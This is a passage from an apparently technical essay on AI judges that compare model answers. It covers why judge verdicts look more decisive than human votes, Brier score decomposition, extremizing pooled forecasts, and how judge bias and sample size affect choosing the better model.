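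Han and Kim compared three judges from different companies. On prompts where all three picked a winner, they all disagreed with the voter 15.8% of the time. If their disagreements were independent, this would have happened only 3.5% of the time. The judges may share a preference that people lack, or those voters may have held a minority view.

Han and Kim point to two results that suggest individual voters play an important role. All three judges reached the same wrong conclusion on only one of the 23 pairs of models with a clear human preference, and they jointly disagreed with voters less often when that preference was stronger. But a cue that reliably identified the stronger model would also produce both results, so they are evidence only against cues that often lead judges to the wrong model.

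Han and Kim also describe an analysis by the Arena team, in which twelve judges compared answers from 1,460 Arena votes. Even when all twelve picked the same answer, the voter agreed only 60.6% of the time. If the judges' choices matched the majority view, people must have been fairly evenly split on the prompts where every judge agreed. That is possible, but the low agreement with voters would be less surprising if the judges also shared some preferences that voters did not.

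### How the method of analysis can create overconfidence

Random error can make a judge look overconfident or underconfident, depending on how the evaluator groups the data. Erev, Wallsten and Budescu (1994), in *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence*, explained a similar contradiction in psychology. Some researchers grouped events by their known probabilities, averaged people's estimates, and found them too close to the middle. Others grouped statements by people's confidence in them, counted how many were true, and found overconfidence. Erev and colleagues reanalysed three studies and found both results in the same data. They also reproduced the pattern with a model in which each estimate was a true judgment plus random error.

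Suppose an AI judge's long-run win rates equal people's for every pair of models, and these rates have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points across pairs. The evaluator estimates each pair's win rate once from about 44 judge verdicts and once from about 44 human votes, so each estimate has a random error of about 7.5 points.

If the errors are independent and roughly bell-shaped, pairs selected by one measured win rate should average only 15²/(15² + 7.5²), or 80%, as far from 50% on the other. Among pairs with a measured human win rate of 80%, the judge's win rate will average about 74%, so the judge's win rates look too close to 50%. Among pairs with a measured judge win rate of 80%, the human win rate will average about 74%, so the same judge looks more decisive than people.

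Gera and colleagues predict the judge's win rate from the human one, so random error in the human votes can't explain why most of their judges looked decisive. They also give extra weight to extreme judge win rates, which can make judges look more decisive. But each judge scored answers to 500 prompts, so its win rates contain less random error than the human ones.

An evaluator without human votes has only the judge's figure. If the judge reports 80% from a small sample, the human win rate will tend to be lower, even if the judge is not decisive at all.

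### Observations that could separate the causes

Each explanation predicts something different when the evaluator changes one part of the comparison.

| Cause of decisiveness | Several people vote on each prompt | Both models' answers have the same style | Evaluator averages the judge's probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority view | Judge's win rates match those from majority votes | Gap between judge and people remains | Gap closes only if the judge's doubts match people's disagreements |
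| Stylistic cue | Judge favours the stronger model even where most people prefer the weaker one | Gap shrinks | Gap remains if the judge is sure of the cue |
| Discarded doubt | Judge's clear verdicts include prompts on which its own probabilities were nearly even | Gap remains | Gap shrinks |

Collecting several votes per prompt is the most direct test, but a few votes may not be enough. If 70% of people prefer A, the majority among three voters favours A only 78% of the time, and among five voters 84%. A judge could always pick the answer most people prefer and still look too decisive compared with panels this small.

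Using data with several votes per pair, Zhang and colleagues found that AI judges kept picking clear winners where people disagreed. This would happen if the judges were picking the answer most people prefer. But the judges also tended to mark down models for refusing unsafe requests or asking what a vague prompt meant. Unless most people share that consistent dislike, it looks more like the judges are responding to a cue.

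Testing whether style sways a judge requires answers with the same content in different styles. The RM-Bench dataset can be used for this because it has a better and a worse answer to each prompt, each written in three styles. But its labels don't show how many people would be swayed too. Removing stylistic differences may also change the human win rate, so a full test would need people and judges to compare the same restyled answers.

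The effect of discarding doubt is the easiest to test, because the evaluator can recalculate the results from probabilities the judge has already produced. Wang and colleagues did this with GPT-4o's ratings of answers that people had also compared. Replacing the mode with the mean reduced the average squared difference from the human votes from 0.145 to 0.097. They measured this on individual pairs of answers, so the result doesn't show how much a model's overall win rate would change.

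Gera and colleagues' results rule out voter disagreement as the only cause, because GPT-4o's α more than doubled between numeric and verbal ratings while the human votes stayed the same. Disagreement might still explain why most set-ups were decisive, but the Arena file doesn't show how different people would have voted on the same pair of answers.

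## What forecasting theory says about sharp predictions

A weather forecaster can be good at telling wet days from dry ones and still give probabilities of rain that are too extreme. Forecasting theory measures this skill separately from the accuracy of the probabilities, which helps explain how an AI judge can exaggerate every win rate and still pick the right model each time.

### Splitting the Brier score

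The usual score for yes-or-no forecasts is the Brier score. If a forecaster gives an event a probability *f*, and *y* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, the score is (*f* − *y*)², averaged over all the forecasts. Lower is better, and always saying 0.5 scores 0.25. A forecaster who believes an event has a 70% chance gets the best expected score by saying 70%, so exaggerating makes the expected score worse.

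In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy split the Brier score into three parts. Researchers still use the split, for example in *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026). To derive it, put all forecasts with the same stated probability into one group. Group *k* holds a share *w*ₖ of the forecasts, its stated probability is *f*ₖ, and a fraction *o*ₖ of its events happen. The group's average score is

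*o*ₖ(1 − *f*ₖ)² + (1 − *o*ₖ)*f*ₖ² = (*f*ₖ − *o*ₖ)² + *o*ₖ(1 − *o*ₖ).

The term (*f*ₖ − *o*ₖ)² is zero if the stated probability matches what happens. The term *o*ₖ(1 − *o*ₖ) remains even then, because the events are still uncertain. If *ō* is the fraction of all events that happen, averaging over the groups gives

Brier score = Σ *w*ₖ(*f*ₖ − *o*ₖ)² − Σ *w*ₖ(*o*ₖ − *ō*)² + *ō*(1 − *ō*).

In order, these terms are calibration error, resolution and base uncertainty. Calibration error is the gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Resolution is how much those frequencies differ between groups, and higher resolution lowers the score. Base uncertainty depends only on how often the events happen, and is largest, at 0.25, when half of them do.

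Suppose a forecaster says 0.9 for half of all events and 0.1 for the other half. The events rated 0.9 happen 70% of the time, and those rated 0.1 happen 30%. Each stated probability is off by 0.2, so the calibration error is 0.2², or 0.04. Each frequency is also 0.2 from the overall rate of 50%, so the resolution is 0.04 as well. The two cancel out, leaving a score of 0.25. Someone who knew nothing and always said 0.5 would get the same score, even though this forecaster picks the right side 70% of the time.

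The table gives the scores for the same events under different stated probabilities.

| Stated probabilities | Calibration error | Resolution | Base uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 and 0.3 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| 0.3 and 0.7 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.37 |
| 0.5 for everything | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

### What relabelling can change

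If the forecaster says 0.7 instead of 0.9 and 0.3 instead of 0.1, the score improves to 0.21 without any new knowledge. The stated probability *f*ₖ appears only in the calibration error. Resolution depends on which events share a group and how often they happen, so changing the stated probabilities doesn't affect it as long as different probabilities stay different.

Resolution doesn't measure whether a forecaster favors the correct outcome more often than not. If the forecaster swaps the two forecasts, giving 0.3 to the more likely events, the resolution is still 0.04 but the forecaster picks the wrong side 70% of the time. A judge that reliably preferred the weaker model would also have high resolution.

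Relabelling forecasts reduces resolution if it merges groups with different outcome rates. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who says 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 equally often has a resolution of 0.05. Rounding 0.8 and 0.6 to 0.7, and 0.4 and 0.2 to 0.3, keeps the calibration perfect but cuts the resolution to 0.04. A judge that reports only "A" or "B" merges prompts in the same way.

The same algebra applies to win rates, with human win rates in place of outcomes. If a judge predicts 65% whenever the human win rate is 60%, and 90% whenever it is 80%, all of its squared error is calibration error. This kind of error made squared error a poor guide to ranking quality in Gera and colleagues' data.

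*How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) compares five scoring rules as rewards for training AI forecasters. Versions with similar Brier scores, an overall measure of forecast quality, differed more clearly in calibration and in discrimination, the ability to tell events that happen from those that don't.

### Why averages need stretching

Extremizing moves a probability away from one half. The standard formula multiplies the log-odds by a factor *a*:

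ln(*p*′/(1 − *p*′)) = *a* × ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)).

This raises the odds to the power *a*, as γ does in Xu and colleagues' model of judges. With *a* = 2, a probability of 0.7 becomes 0.84. Extremizing doesn't help a forecaster whose probabilities are already right. With *a* = 2.6, for example, the calibrated forecaster in the table would say 0.9 instead of 0.7, as the overconfident one does, and the Brier score would rise from 0.21 to 0.25.

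Forecasters extremize mainly because they often average several forecasts, and averages tend to be too cautious. *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (Baron, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) gives two explanations, which *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (Peng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) summarises: the probability scale is compressed at its ends, and forecasters hold partly independent information.

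Compression matters because random errors near the end of the scale can be larger toward the middle than toward the end. Suppose the right probability is 0.95, and three forecasters say 0.99, 0.95 and 0.81. In log-odds, 0.99 and 0.81 are about equally far from 0.95, but the average of the three probabilities is only 0.92, while the median is still 0.95.

*AIA Forecaster* (2025), a report on an AI forecasting system, found that the median did better than the mean for human forecasters too. On 498 questions, the median forecast from members of the public scored 0.1450 and the mean scored 0.1586, where lower is better. For superforecasters, who have strong records, the median scored 0.1110 and the mean 0.1123. We would expect the larger gain for the public if their forecasts contain more random error.

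When forecasters have independent information, their average can be too close to 1/2 even if neither makes an error. Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?*, imagine a coin whose chance of heads could be anything from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. Two forecasters each see a different flip. A forecaster who sees heads should put the chance of heads on the next flip at 2/3. If both see heads, their average is also 2/3, but the right forecast given both flips is 3/4.

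| What the two forecasters see | How often | Average forecast | Right forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two heads | 1/3 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| One head, one tail | 1/3 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Two tails | 1/3 | 0.33 | 0.25 |

Each forecaster alone is perfectly calibrated and has an expected Brier score of 0.222. Their average uses both flips, so it scores better, at 0.213, but it is not calibrated. Extremizing the average with *a* ≈ 1.6 gives the right forecast in every row and lowers the score to 0.208.

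Ranjan and Gneiting proved in 2010 that any weighted average of two or more different calibrated forecasts is uncalibrated and too close to the base rate, the overall frequency of such events. Satopää and Ungar (2015), in *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts*, extended the proof to forecasts of any quantity. They point out that averaged forecasts never vary more than those of the most variable forecaster, while the best possible combination of the forecasts would vary at least that much.

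Satopää and Ungar say that such averages lack resolution, using "resolution" to mean the distance between the stated forecasts and the base rate. Under Murphy's definition, averaging the two coin forecasters' predictions loses no resolution. Extremizing can fix the average completely because only its stated probabilities are wrong.

### How much depends on shared evidence

Suppose an event starts with a 50% chance, and three forecasters each see some evidence and forecast 0.7. Each forecaster's evidence has raised the odds from 1:1 to 7:3. If the three pieces of evidence are independent given the outcome, Bayes' rule multiplies the three odds to give (7/3)³, or about 12.7:1, which is a probability of 0.93. If all three forecasters read the same report, there is only one piece of evidence, and the combined forecast stays at 0.7.

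In the extremizing formula, *a* is 3 for independent evidence and 1 for identical evidence. For cases in between, suppose the forecasters' evidence is equally strong and bell-shaped, and let ρ be the correlation between any two pieces once the outcome is fixed. The right factor for *k* forecasters is then

*a* = *k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)ρ).

| Correlation ρ | Factor *a* | Three forecasts of 0.7 combine to |
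|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 0.93 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.78 |
| 0.8 | 1.15 | 0.73 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.70 |

Forecasts alone don't show how much evidence the forecasters share. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar, 2015) illustrates this with a basket containing a fair coin and a two-headed coin. Someone draws a coin at random, and two forecasters each see one flip of it land heads. Each puts the chance that the coin is two-headed at 2/3. The right combined forecast is 2/3 if they saw the same flip and 4/5 if they saw different flips of it.

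Satopää and colleagues model the available information as a large pool of small pieces, some for the event and some against it. The event happens if the pieces add up to a positive total, and each forecaster sees the sum of only some of them. How far to extremize the average forecast depends on how much the forecasters' pieces overlap. An older approach assumes that everyone estimates the same true probability with random errors, which would make averaging a sensible way to reduce them. They consider that assumption a poor description of people who know different things.

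The right direction to extremize also depends on the base rate. Satopää and Ungar give the example of a region where it rains on 20% of days and the average forecast for tomorrow is 30%. The forecasters have seen signs of rain, so extremizing should raise the 30%, even though that moves it towards one half. If three forecasters with independent evidence all gave 30%, the right combined forecast would be 56%. Extremizing around one half with *a* = 3 would instead give 7%.

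### When to stretch less, or in reverse

An average of forecasts can be too extreme. Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues (2017), in *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts*, trace this to evidence that all the forecasters have but the person combining their forecasts doesn't. The right correction in that case is antiextremizing, which moves the average back towards the base rate.

The coin with an unknown chance of heads shows how this can happen. Suppose two forecasters see the same two flips, both heads, and each also sees one flip of their own. One sees a third head and forecasts 4/5, while the other sees a tail and forecasts 3/5. Their average is 0.70, which is too high because it counts the two shared heads twice. There were only four flips, three of them heads, so the right forecast is 4/6, or about 0.67.

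This is consistent with Ranjan and Gneiting's proof, which is about the average's performance over all cases, because an average can be too cautious overall and still be too extreme in a particular case. Lichtendahl and colleagues expect shared information to be common when the forecasters are statistical models, because models that learn from the same data often pick up similar features.

Neyman and Roughgarden study how far to extremize when the overlap is unknown. Their method multiplies the average forecast's distance from the base rate by a factor chosen to perform reasonably well in the worst case, assuming that each new forecaster adds less information than the one before. The factor grows with the number of forecasters. It is 1.29 for two and 1.42 for three, and approaches √3, or about 1.73, for large groups. Three forecasts of 0.7 with a base rate of 0.5 therefore become 0.5 + 1.42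 × 0.2, or 0.78.

For three forecasters, this guarantees at least 59.6% of the improvement over the base rate that someone with all their evidence could achieve, compared with 52.0% for plain averaging. Neither guarantee holds if pieces of evidence are useful only in combination. For example, if two forecasters each see one of two random bits, and the event is that the bits differ, both will say 0.5 and extremizing won't help.

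The method also seems to work on human forecasts. *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* compares several ways of combining forecasts on 899 resolved questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. Neyman and Roughgarden's factor outperformed most of the other methods and did about as well as a tuned constant factor.

### What happened when AI forecasters extremized

*AIA Forecaster* improved its score more by extremizing than by averaging. Averaging ten runs per question improved the score on the 498 questions from 0.1182 for a single run to 0.1140, and extremizing the average improved it further to 0.1076. The system multiplied the log-odds by √3, a factor taken from Neyman and Roughgarden, whose method instead multiplies the distance from the base rate. The log-odds version turns a forecast of 0.7 into 0.81, while theirs would give 0.85 with a base rate of 0.5.

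A year later, the same lab applied the same √3 factor to forecasts from GPT-5.1 with web search on 1,587 questions, and this time the Brier score got 1.7% worse (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026, *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*). Kevin Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, fitted the adjustment to past results instead of fixing it in advance. He found no clear overall gain for Gemini 3.1 Pro, although preliminary tests showed small gains for Kimi K2.5.

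Extremizing helps only if the original forecasts are too cautious. A factor of √3 moves a forecast of 0.6 to 0.67, which lowers the expected Brier score only if such events happen more than about 63% of the time. Forecasts on the wrong side of 0.5 get worse. An evaluator therefore can't reuse one AI system's factor for another without checking it against outcomes. Even for the AIA system, a factor fitted on a different set of questions improved the Brier score less, to 0.1104.

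Methods that reduced noise or added information worked better for Yuan and colleagues. Averaging ten runs improved the Brier score by 6.6%. Training a small model to read the original forecaster's reasoning and reconcile forecasts on related questions improved it by 9.3%, but the gain fell to 2.7% when they withheld the reasoning. This fits the decomposition of the Brier score, since new information can raise resolution, whereas stretching every forecast by a fixed rule changes the forecasts' values without adding information.

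AI forecasters also share many of their errors, which limits how far anyone should extremize their average. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found a correlation of 0.77 between different models' errors. By the usual formula for averaging correlated errors, three such models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) also found that many leading models made highly correlated forecasts. The best combinations it tested used models that were both accurate and different from one another.

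Independent errors also matter in methods that learn how much weight to give each model. In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026), the size of a model's weight correlated with the independence of its errors (0.48) but hardly at all with its individual accuracy. Peng and colleagues combined 1,121 pairs of weaker models. With learned weights, 28% of the pairs matched or beat the strongest model in the same group, compared with 6% with simple averages. Recalibrating the models individually could not generally explain the gains.

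### Votes as evidence and votes as the answer

A decisive judge's win rates resemble a pool of votes that has been extremized, meaning its vote share has been pushed toward 0% or 100%. Whether extremizing is appropriate depends on what people are voting on. Suppose 70 of 100 people prefer A's answer to a programming question. If only one answer works, and each person independently has a 70% chance of recognising it, then A's answer is almost certainly the one that works. A judge that picks A every time therefore reflects the evidence better than one that picks A 70% of the time.

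If the answers differ only in style, the votes aren't evidence of a hidden correct answer. About 70% of people prefer A, and collecting more votes makes that estimate more precise without moving it towards 100%. A judge that reports a 93% preference for A overstates that share. Extremizing is therefore suited to predicting which answer is better, but not to estimating what share of people prefer it.

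The comparison with pooled votes also has limits. The reason to extremize a pooled forecast is that its contributors hold different evidence. A judge is a single model, and if it follows a cue, its win rates could match those of an extremized pool even though it pooled no evidence.

Using several judges doesn't necessarily solve this. If Han and Kim's three judges shared a preference that voters lacked, counting their agreement as three independent pieces of evidence would overstate the case for the judges' choice.

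One half is a natural base rate if the labels A and B are arbitrary, but it may not be if they distinguish, say, a new version from an old one. Suppose four in five of a developer's new versions are better than the ones they replace, so the odds before any testing are 4 to 1 in favour of the new version. If the judge's verdicts alone would give odds of 2 to 1 in favour of the old version, the combined odds are still 2 to 1 in favour of the new one. Including the base rate therefore changes the choice, which extremizing around one half can never do.

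### Stretching before and after the count

In the company's comparison, extremizing A's 68% win rate with *a* = 2 gives 82%. The choice is still A, because raising odds to a positive power never moves them from one side of 1 to the other. Gera and colleagues' curve also preserves the choice, as does any other strictly increasing formula that leaves 50% unchanged.

Extremizing also adds no statistical confidence. A 68% win rate from 25 prompts is 1.9 standard errors above one half. Putting the extremized rate of 82% into the same standard error formula would make the lead look like 4.2 standard errors. But the evidence is still 17 wins to 8, and a correct calculation would widen the margin of error along with the lead. The probability that the judge favours A in the long run stays at about 96%.

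The choice can change if the evaluator extremizes the win rates before averaging them. Suppose model X wins 95% of the time against one opponent and 45% against another, averaging 70%. Model Y wins 68% against both, so X ranks higher. With *a* = 2, X's average stays at 70% while Y's rises to 82%, which puts Y ahead. Ratings from a Bradley–Terry model avoid this if the win rates fit that model exactly, because extremizing then multiplies every gap between ratings by the same factor.

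The order of rounding and averaging also matters within a single pair of models. Suppose 55% of people prefer A on each of 60 prompts, and 10% prefer A on each of another 40. The human win rate for A is 37%, so people prefer B overall. A judge that correctly reports the majority view on every prompt gives A 60 wins out of 100. Its verdicts round each share to 0% or 100% before the evaluator averages them, so the 60 narrow preferences for A outweigh the 40 strong preferences for B.

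A decisive judge can therefore improve the choice only if its individual verdicts are more informative. A single human vote depends partly on who happens to vote. A judge that reliably reports the majority view removes that randomness, so it may need fewer prompts to identify the preferred model. Extremizing a finished win rate can't do this, because the randomness is already in the count. But consistent verdicts aren't enough, because a judge that follows a cue may just as consistently favour the wrong model.

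## When sharper verdicts make small samples more reliable

Gera and colleagues say the practical benefit of decisive judges is better decisions from small samples. A short calculation gives the size of this benefit, but it disappears if the judge is so biased that the better model would win less than half of the comparisons in the long run.

### How many verdicts a decision needs

Suppose people prefer A, and each verdict favours A with probability *w*, independently of the others. Out of *n* verdicts, A wins *nw* on average, with a standard deviation of √(*nw*(1 − *w*)). A comes out ahead if it wins more than *n*/2. The average lies above that threshold by *n*(*w* − ½), which in standard deviations is

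*z* = √*n* × (*w* − ½)/√(*w*(1 − *w*)).

The chance that A comes out ahead is roughly the share of a bell curve that lies below *z*, and it reaches 95% when *z* is 1.645. Solving for *n* gives

*n* ≈ 2.7 × *w*(1 − *w*)/(*w* − ½)².

The formula also works for human votes, with the human win rate in place of *w*. If people prefer A 60% of the time, it takes about 65 votes to put A ahead with 95% probability. A judge with α = 3 would prefer A 68.3% of the time, so it would take about 18 verdicts. (Exact calculations with odd-sized samples give 67 votes and 19 verdicts.) With the median α in Gera and colleagues' study, it would take about 26 verdicts.

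The table compares human votes with verdicts from the α = 3 judge, assuming no judge bias. The chances for samples of 25 are exact.

| Human win rate | Judge win rate | 25 votes put A ahead | 25 verdicts put A ahead | Votes for 95% | Verdicts for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | 53.7% | 58.0% | 64.8% | 1,690 | 480 |
| 55% | 59.3% | 69.4% | 82.8% | 268 | 76 |
| 60% | 68.3% | 84.6% | 97.2% | 65 | 18 |

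With 25 prompts, the judge helps most when the human win rate is between about 55% and 60%. At 80%, 25 human votes already pick the right model 99.96% of the time, which leaves almost no room for improvement. At 52%, 25 verdicts from either humans or the judge are little better than a coin flip.

When two models are close, the number of verdicts or votes needed is roughly inversely proportional to (*w* − ½)². If a judge's *w* is twice as far from ½ as people's, the judge needs about a quarter as many verdicts as people need votes.

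An α = 3 judge has the win rates of a majority vote among five people, but 18 of its verdicts are only as informative as 65 individual votes, rather than 90, because a majority verdict doesn't show whether the panel split 3–2 or 5–0. Ties don't help separate the models, so if 15% of prompts end in a tie, the evaluator needs about 21 prompts to get 18 verdicts.

### What judge bias does to the calculation

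The table assumes that the judge exaggerates human preferences and does nothing else. A simple way to add judge bias is to write the judge's log-odds as a straight line in the human log-odds:

ln(*w*/(1 − *w*)) = *b* + *k* × ln(*h*/(1 − *h*)).

Here *h* is the human win rate for A and *w* is the judge's. The factor *k* measures decisiveness, like γ in Xu and colleagues' model. The term *b* is the judge's lean towards A, or towards B if it is negative, and it can differ from pair to pair. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) also adds bias terms to a Bradley–Terry model, but its terms depend on the order of the answers and on features such as how elaborate each answer is. Among the fifteen judges it tested, the cheap ones strongly preferred longer answers and the frontier ones showed no such preference. An evaluator therefore can't reuse one judge's *b* for another.

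Suppose people prefer A 55% of the time, which is a log-odds of 0.20. A judge with *k* = 2 and no bias doubles this to 0.40, a win rate of 59.9%. If the same judge has *b* = −0.5, the log-odds become 0.40 − 0.50 = −0.10, so A wins only 47.5% of the time and B comes out ahead. The next table shows how often each source would put A ahead.

| Sample size | Human votes | Judge with *k* = 2, *b* = 0 | Judge with *k* = 2, *b* = −0.5 |
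|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 69% | 84% | 40% |
| 101 | 84% | 98% | 31% |
| 1,001 | 99.9% | almost 100% | 6% |

With 25 verdicts from the biased judge, the company still chooses A two times in five, but only by chance. A larger sample makes that less likely, and with 1,001 verdicts the company chooses B 94% of the time. The interval around the judge's win rate would narrow as usual and give no sign of a problem.

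The judge gets the direction right only if *k* times the human log-odds is larger than its lean towards B. With *b* = −0.5 and *k* = 2, it picks the wrong model when people prefer A between 50% and 56.2% of the time. With *k* = 1, that range extends to 62.2%. Greater decisiveness (a larger *k*) therefore makes the bias matter less, as well as reducing sampling error.

The second benefit requires that *b* stay the same as *k* rises. Scaling up the judge's whole output scales up its bias too. For example, a judge with *k* = 1 and *b* = −0.25 has a win rate for A of 48.8% in the same pair. Doubling its log-odds produces the judge above, with *k* = 2, *b* = −0.5 and a win rate of 47.5%. Both judges are wrong about the same pairs, but with 1,001 verdicts the milder one picks B 78% of the time and the sharper one 94%. Sharper verdicts are an improvement if the judge tracks human preferences more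 closely, but if its whole output is exaggerated, bias included, it needs fewer verdicts to settle on its wrong answers.

A lean of 0.5 is not unusual. In Gera and colleagues' data, judges' biases towards individual models had a standard deviation of 6 to 14 percentage points after correcting for decisiveness. For probabilities near one half, a percentage point is about 0.04 in log-odds, so that range is roughly 0.24 to 0.56. A comparison involves two models, so if the judge's biases towards them are independent, the standard deviation of *b* is √2 times larger, or about 0.35 to 0.79.

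Newer judges also give biased win rates when used without correction. Lee and colleagues found this with GPT-4.1, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, which they tested on answers from six Chatbot Arena models. The errors could change the models' ranking.

A judge's agreement rate with people reveals little about *b*. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that a judge which agrees with the true labels on a share *r* of cases can still misstate a model's score by 1 − *r* in either direction, if all its mistakes favour the same side. GPT-4 agreed with experts 85% of the time in Zheng and colleagues' study. At that rate, a human win rate of 55% could appear as anything from 40% to 70%, and agreement alone would guarantee the right direction only for human win rates above 65%. This is a worst case, because real mistakes rarely all favour one side.

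Dorner and colleagues also describe how an accurate judge can rank models backwards. Suppose the judge labels yes-or-no questions, and every candidate model correctly answers all the questions the judge does, plus some the judge gets wrong. Each additional correct answer then contradicts the judge's label and lowers the model's score, so the best model comes last. They illustrate this with GPT-4 labelling a multiple-choice exam for Claude Sonnet and for imaginary versions of Sonnet with some wrong answers corrected. GPT-4 was right on 84% of the questions, but its labels still put the models badly out of order.

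### When a few human votes beat unlimited verdicts

If the judge's bias has reversed which model it favors, as it has when the better model wins only 47.5% of verdicts, one human vote is more reliable than any number of verdicts. The vote picks the better model 55% of the time, while the majority of an unlimited number of verdicts would always pick the worse one.

The evaluator doesn't know in advance which pairs are reversed, so the useful comparison is an average over many pairs. Let *H* be the human log-odds in favour of the preferred model. Suppose *b* is normally distributed across pairs with mean zero and standard deviation σ. With unlimited verdicts, the evaluator picks the right model whenever *b* is greater than −*kH*, which happens with probability Φ(*kH*/σ), where Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution.

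For human votes, when the two models are fairly close, *h* − ½ is about *H*/4 and √(*h*(1 − *h*)) is about ½. Putting these into the formula for *z* shows that *m* votes pick the right model with probability Φ(√*m* × *H*/2). The two probabilities are equal when

*m* = 4*k*²/σ².

Because *H* cancels out, the break-even number of votes depends on how decisive and how biased the judge is, and hardly at all on how close the models are. With *k* = 2 and σ = 0.5, the break-even number is 64 votes per pair. An evaluator who can collect more than that will choose correctly more often with human votes alone than with unlimited verdicts from the judge.

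A finite number of verdicts adds sampling error to the judge's side. In log-odds, *n* verdicts near one half have a standard error of about 2/√*n*, and including it gives the number of human votes that *n* verdicts are worth:

*m* = *k*²/(1/*n* + σ²/4).

| Verdicts | *k* = 1, σ = 0.5 | *k* = 2, σ = 0 | *k* = 2, σ = 0.5 | *k* = 2, σ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 10 votes | 100 votes | 39 votes | 20 votes |
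| 100 | 14 | 400 | 55 | 24 |
| Unlimited | 16 | Unlimited | 64 | 25 |

When a decisive judge is moderately biased, its first 25 verdicts are worth more human votes than all its later verdicts combined. Continuing to collect verdicts is worthwhile only for the unbiased judge. These results assume that the voters are a fair sample of the people whose preferences matter. If the company's customers want something different from the voters, human votes are biased too, and their value also has a limit, however many are collected.

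Measured errors follow the same pattern. *Accelerating Unbiased LLM Evaluation via Synthetic Feedback* (2025) measures the squared error of win-rate estimates on data from Chatbot Arena and the MT-Bench test. As the sample grows, the error of the human estimates shrinks to zero, while the error of the judge-only estimates stays high. But a large squared error doesn't mean that the judge picks the wrong model.

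### An older version of the trade-off

Researchers in machine translation faced this choice before AI judges existed. They could pay people to rate translations, or use a crude but steady automatic metric that compared each translation with a reference written by a person. In one official comparison from 2020, human raters and most metrics disagreed about which of two translation systems was better. When the organisers repeated the human evaluation, the new ratings agreed with the metrics.

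Wei and Jia (2021), in *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level*, offered a statistical explanation that treats human ratings as unbiased but variable, and metrics as biased but steady. Their data came from four years of an annual translation competition and covered 261 systems, 1,324 system pairs, and about 1,300 to 5,600 human ratings per system on a scale from 0 to 100. They resampled the ratings and translations 10,000 times to estimate how often each method would pick the worse system, and how much of that error came from bias.

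The best metric overall was BERTScore, which uses a language model to measure how similar a translation is to the reference. It would have picked the wrong system in 8.6% of pairs even with unlimited translations to score. The limited test sets added only 1.3 points. For BLEU, an older metric based on shared word sequences, the figures were 12.7% and 0.7 points. The full human evaluation had an error of 4.7%, all of it from sampling. The human error rises as the number of ratings falls, and it equals BERTScore's at about 600 ratings per system. With fewer ratings than that, an evaluator would have done better on average by using BERTScore.

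Some of the variation in human scores comes from raters disagreeing about a translation, and the rest from some translations being better than others. To separate the two, Wei and Jia imagined a perfect annotator who always gives a translation its average human score. This annotator would still need 300 ratings per system to match BERTScore. Depending on the year, removing all the disagreement between raters would have reduced the number of ratings needed by a factor of only 1.5 to 2.5. Similarly, an AI judge whose only advantage is removing the luck of who happens to vote still needs many prompts when most of the variation comes from the prompts.

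Wei and Jia also argue that metrics have an advantage when two systems are close in quality. Detecting a difference of one point out of 100 would take at least 10,000 ratings even from the perfect annotator, and the five best Chinese-to-English systems in 2019 were within three points of each other. BERTScore showed a statistically significant difference in more than half of the pairs where the human ratings did not. But significance shows only that the metric consistently scores one system higher, not that the system is better, and a small bias can reverse the ranking of a close pair. The evidence that metrics have an advantage when there are few ratings is much stronger.

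The advantage also depends on the task. Low variance was worth 600 ratings in the earlier task, but it gave the metrics no advantage when Wei and Jia repeated the analysis on 17 systems that summarise text. Three experts had each rated 100 summaries per system, and no metric came close to the experts, however few expert ratings Wei and Jia used. The choice made using ROUGE, the standard metric, differed from the experts' choice in 29.6% of pairs, and nearly all of the error was bias.

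Their human ratings may also have been biased. Most came from crowd workers, and later work found that metrics can agree with professional linguists more closely than crowd workers do.

### The study cited for the small-sample benefit

Gera and colleagues write that extreme win rates help users decide from fewer answers, citing *Label-Efficient Model Selection for Text Generation* (Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues, 2024). That paper presents DiffUse, a method for choosing which prompts to evaluate, and doesn't examine decisive judges.

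DiffUse starts with both models' answers to a large set of prompts. It converts each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and for each prompt subtracts one model's list from the other's. It then groups the prompts by these differences and selects one from each group for a person or an AI judge to evaluate. Many of the prompts whose two answers are nearly the same fall into one or two large groups, so few of them are selected, and the selected prompts tend to have answers that differ a lot.

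Ashury-Tahan and colleagues tested DiffUse on 666 pairs of models and six sets of summarising and question-answering tasks. It identified the better model more often than random selection did, and in some cases needed 75% fewer evaluations. It also exaggerated the better model's lead, especially in small samples. They attribute the method's success to this exaggeration. When the estimated lead is too large on average, chance is less likely to make the better model look worse, which is also why a decisive judge can help.

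The likeness is limited because DiffUse makes the sample more lopsided by choosing prompts, while the standard for evaluating the answers stays the same. That standard also decided which model counted as better on the full test, so judge bias (*b* above) was zero by construction. The standard was an automatic score that compared answers with reference answers, and the paper used no human preferences or AI verdicts. DiffUse therefore supports the claim that a lead exaggerated in the right direction makes small samples more reliable, but it can't show that a particular judge exaggerates in the right direction.

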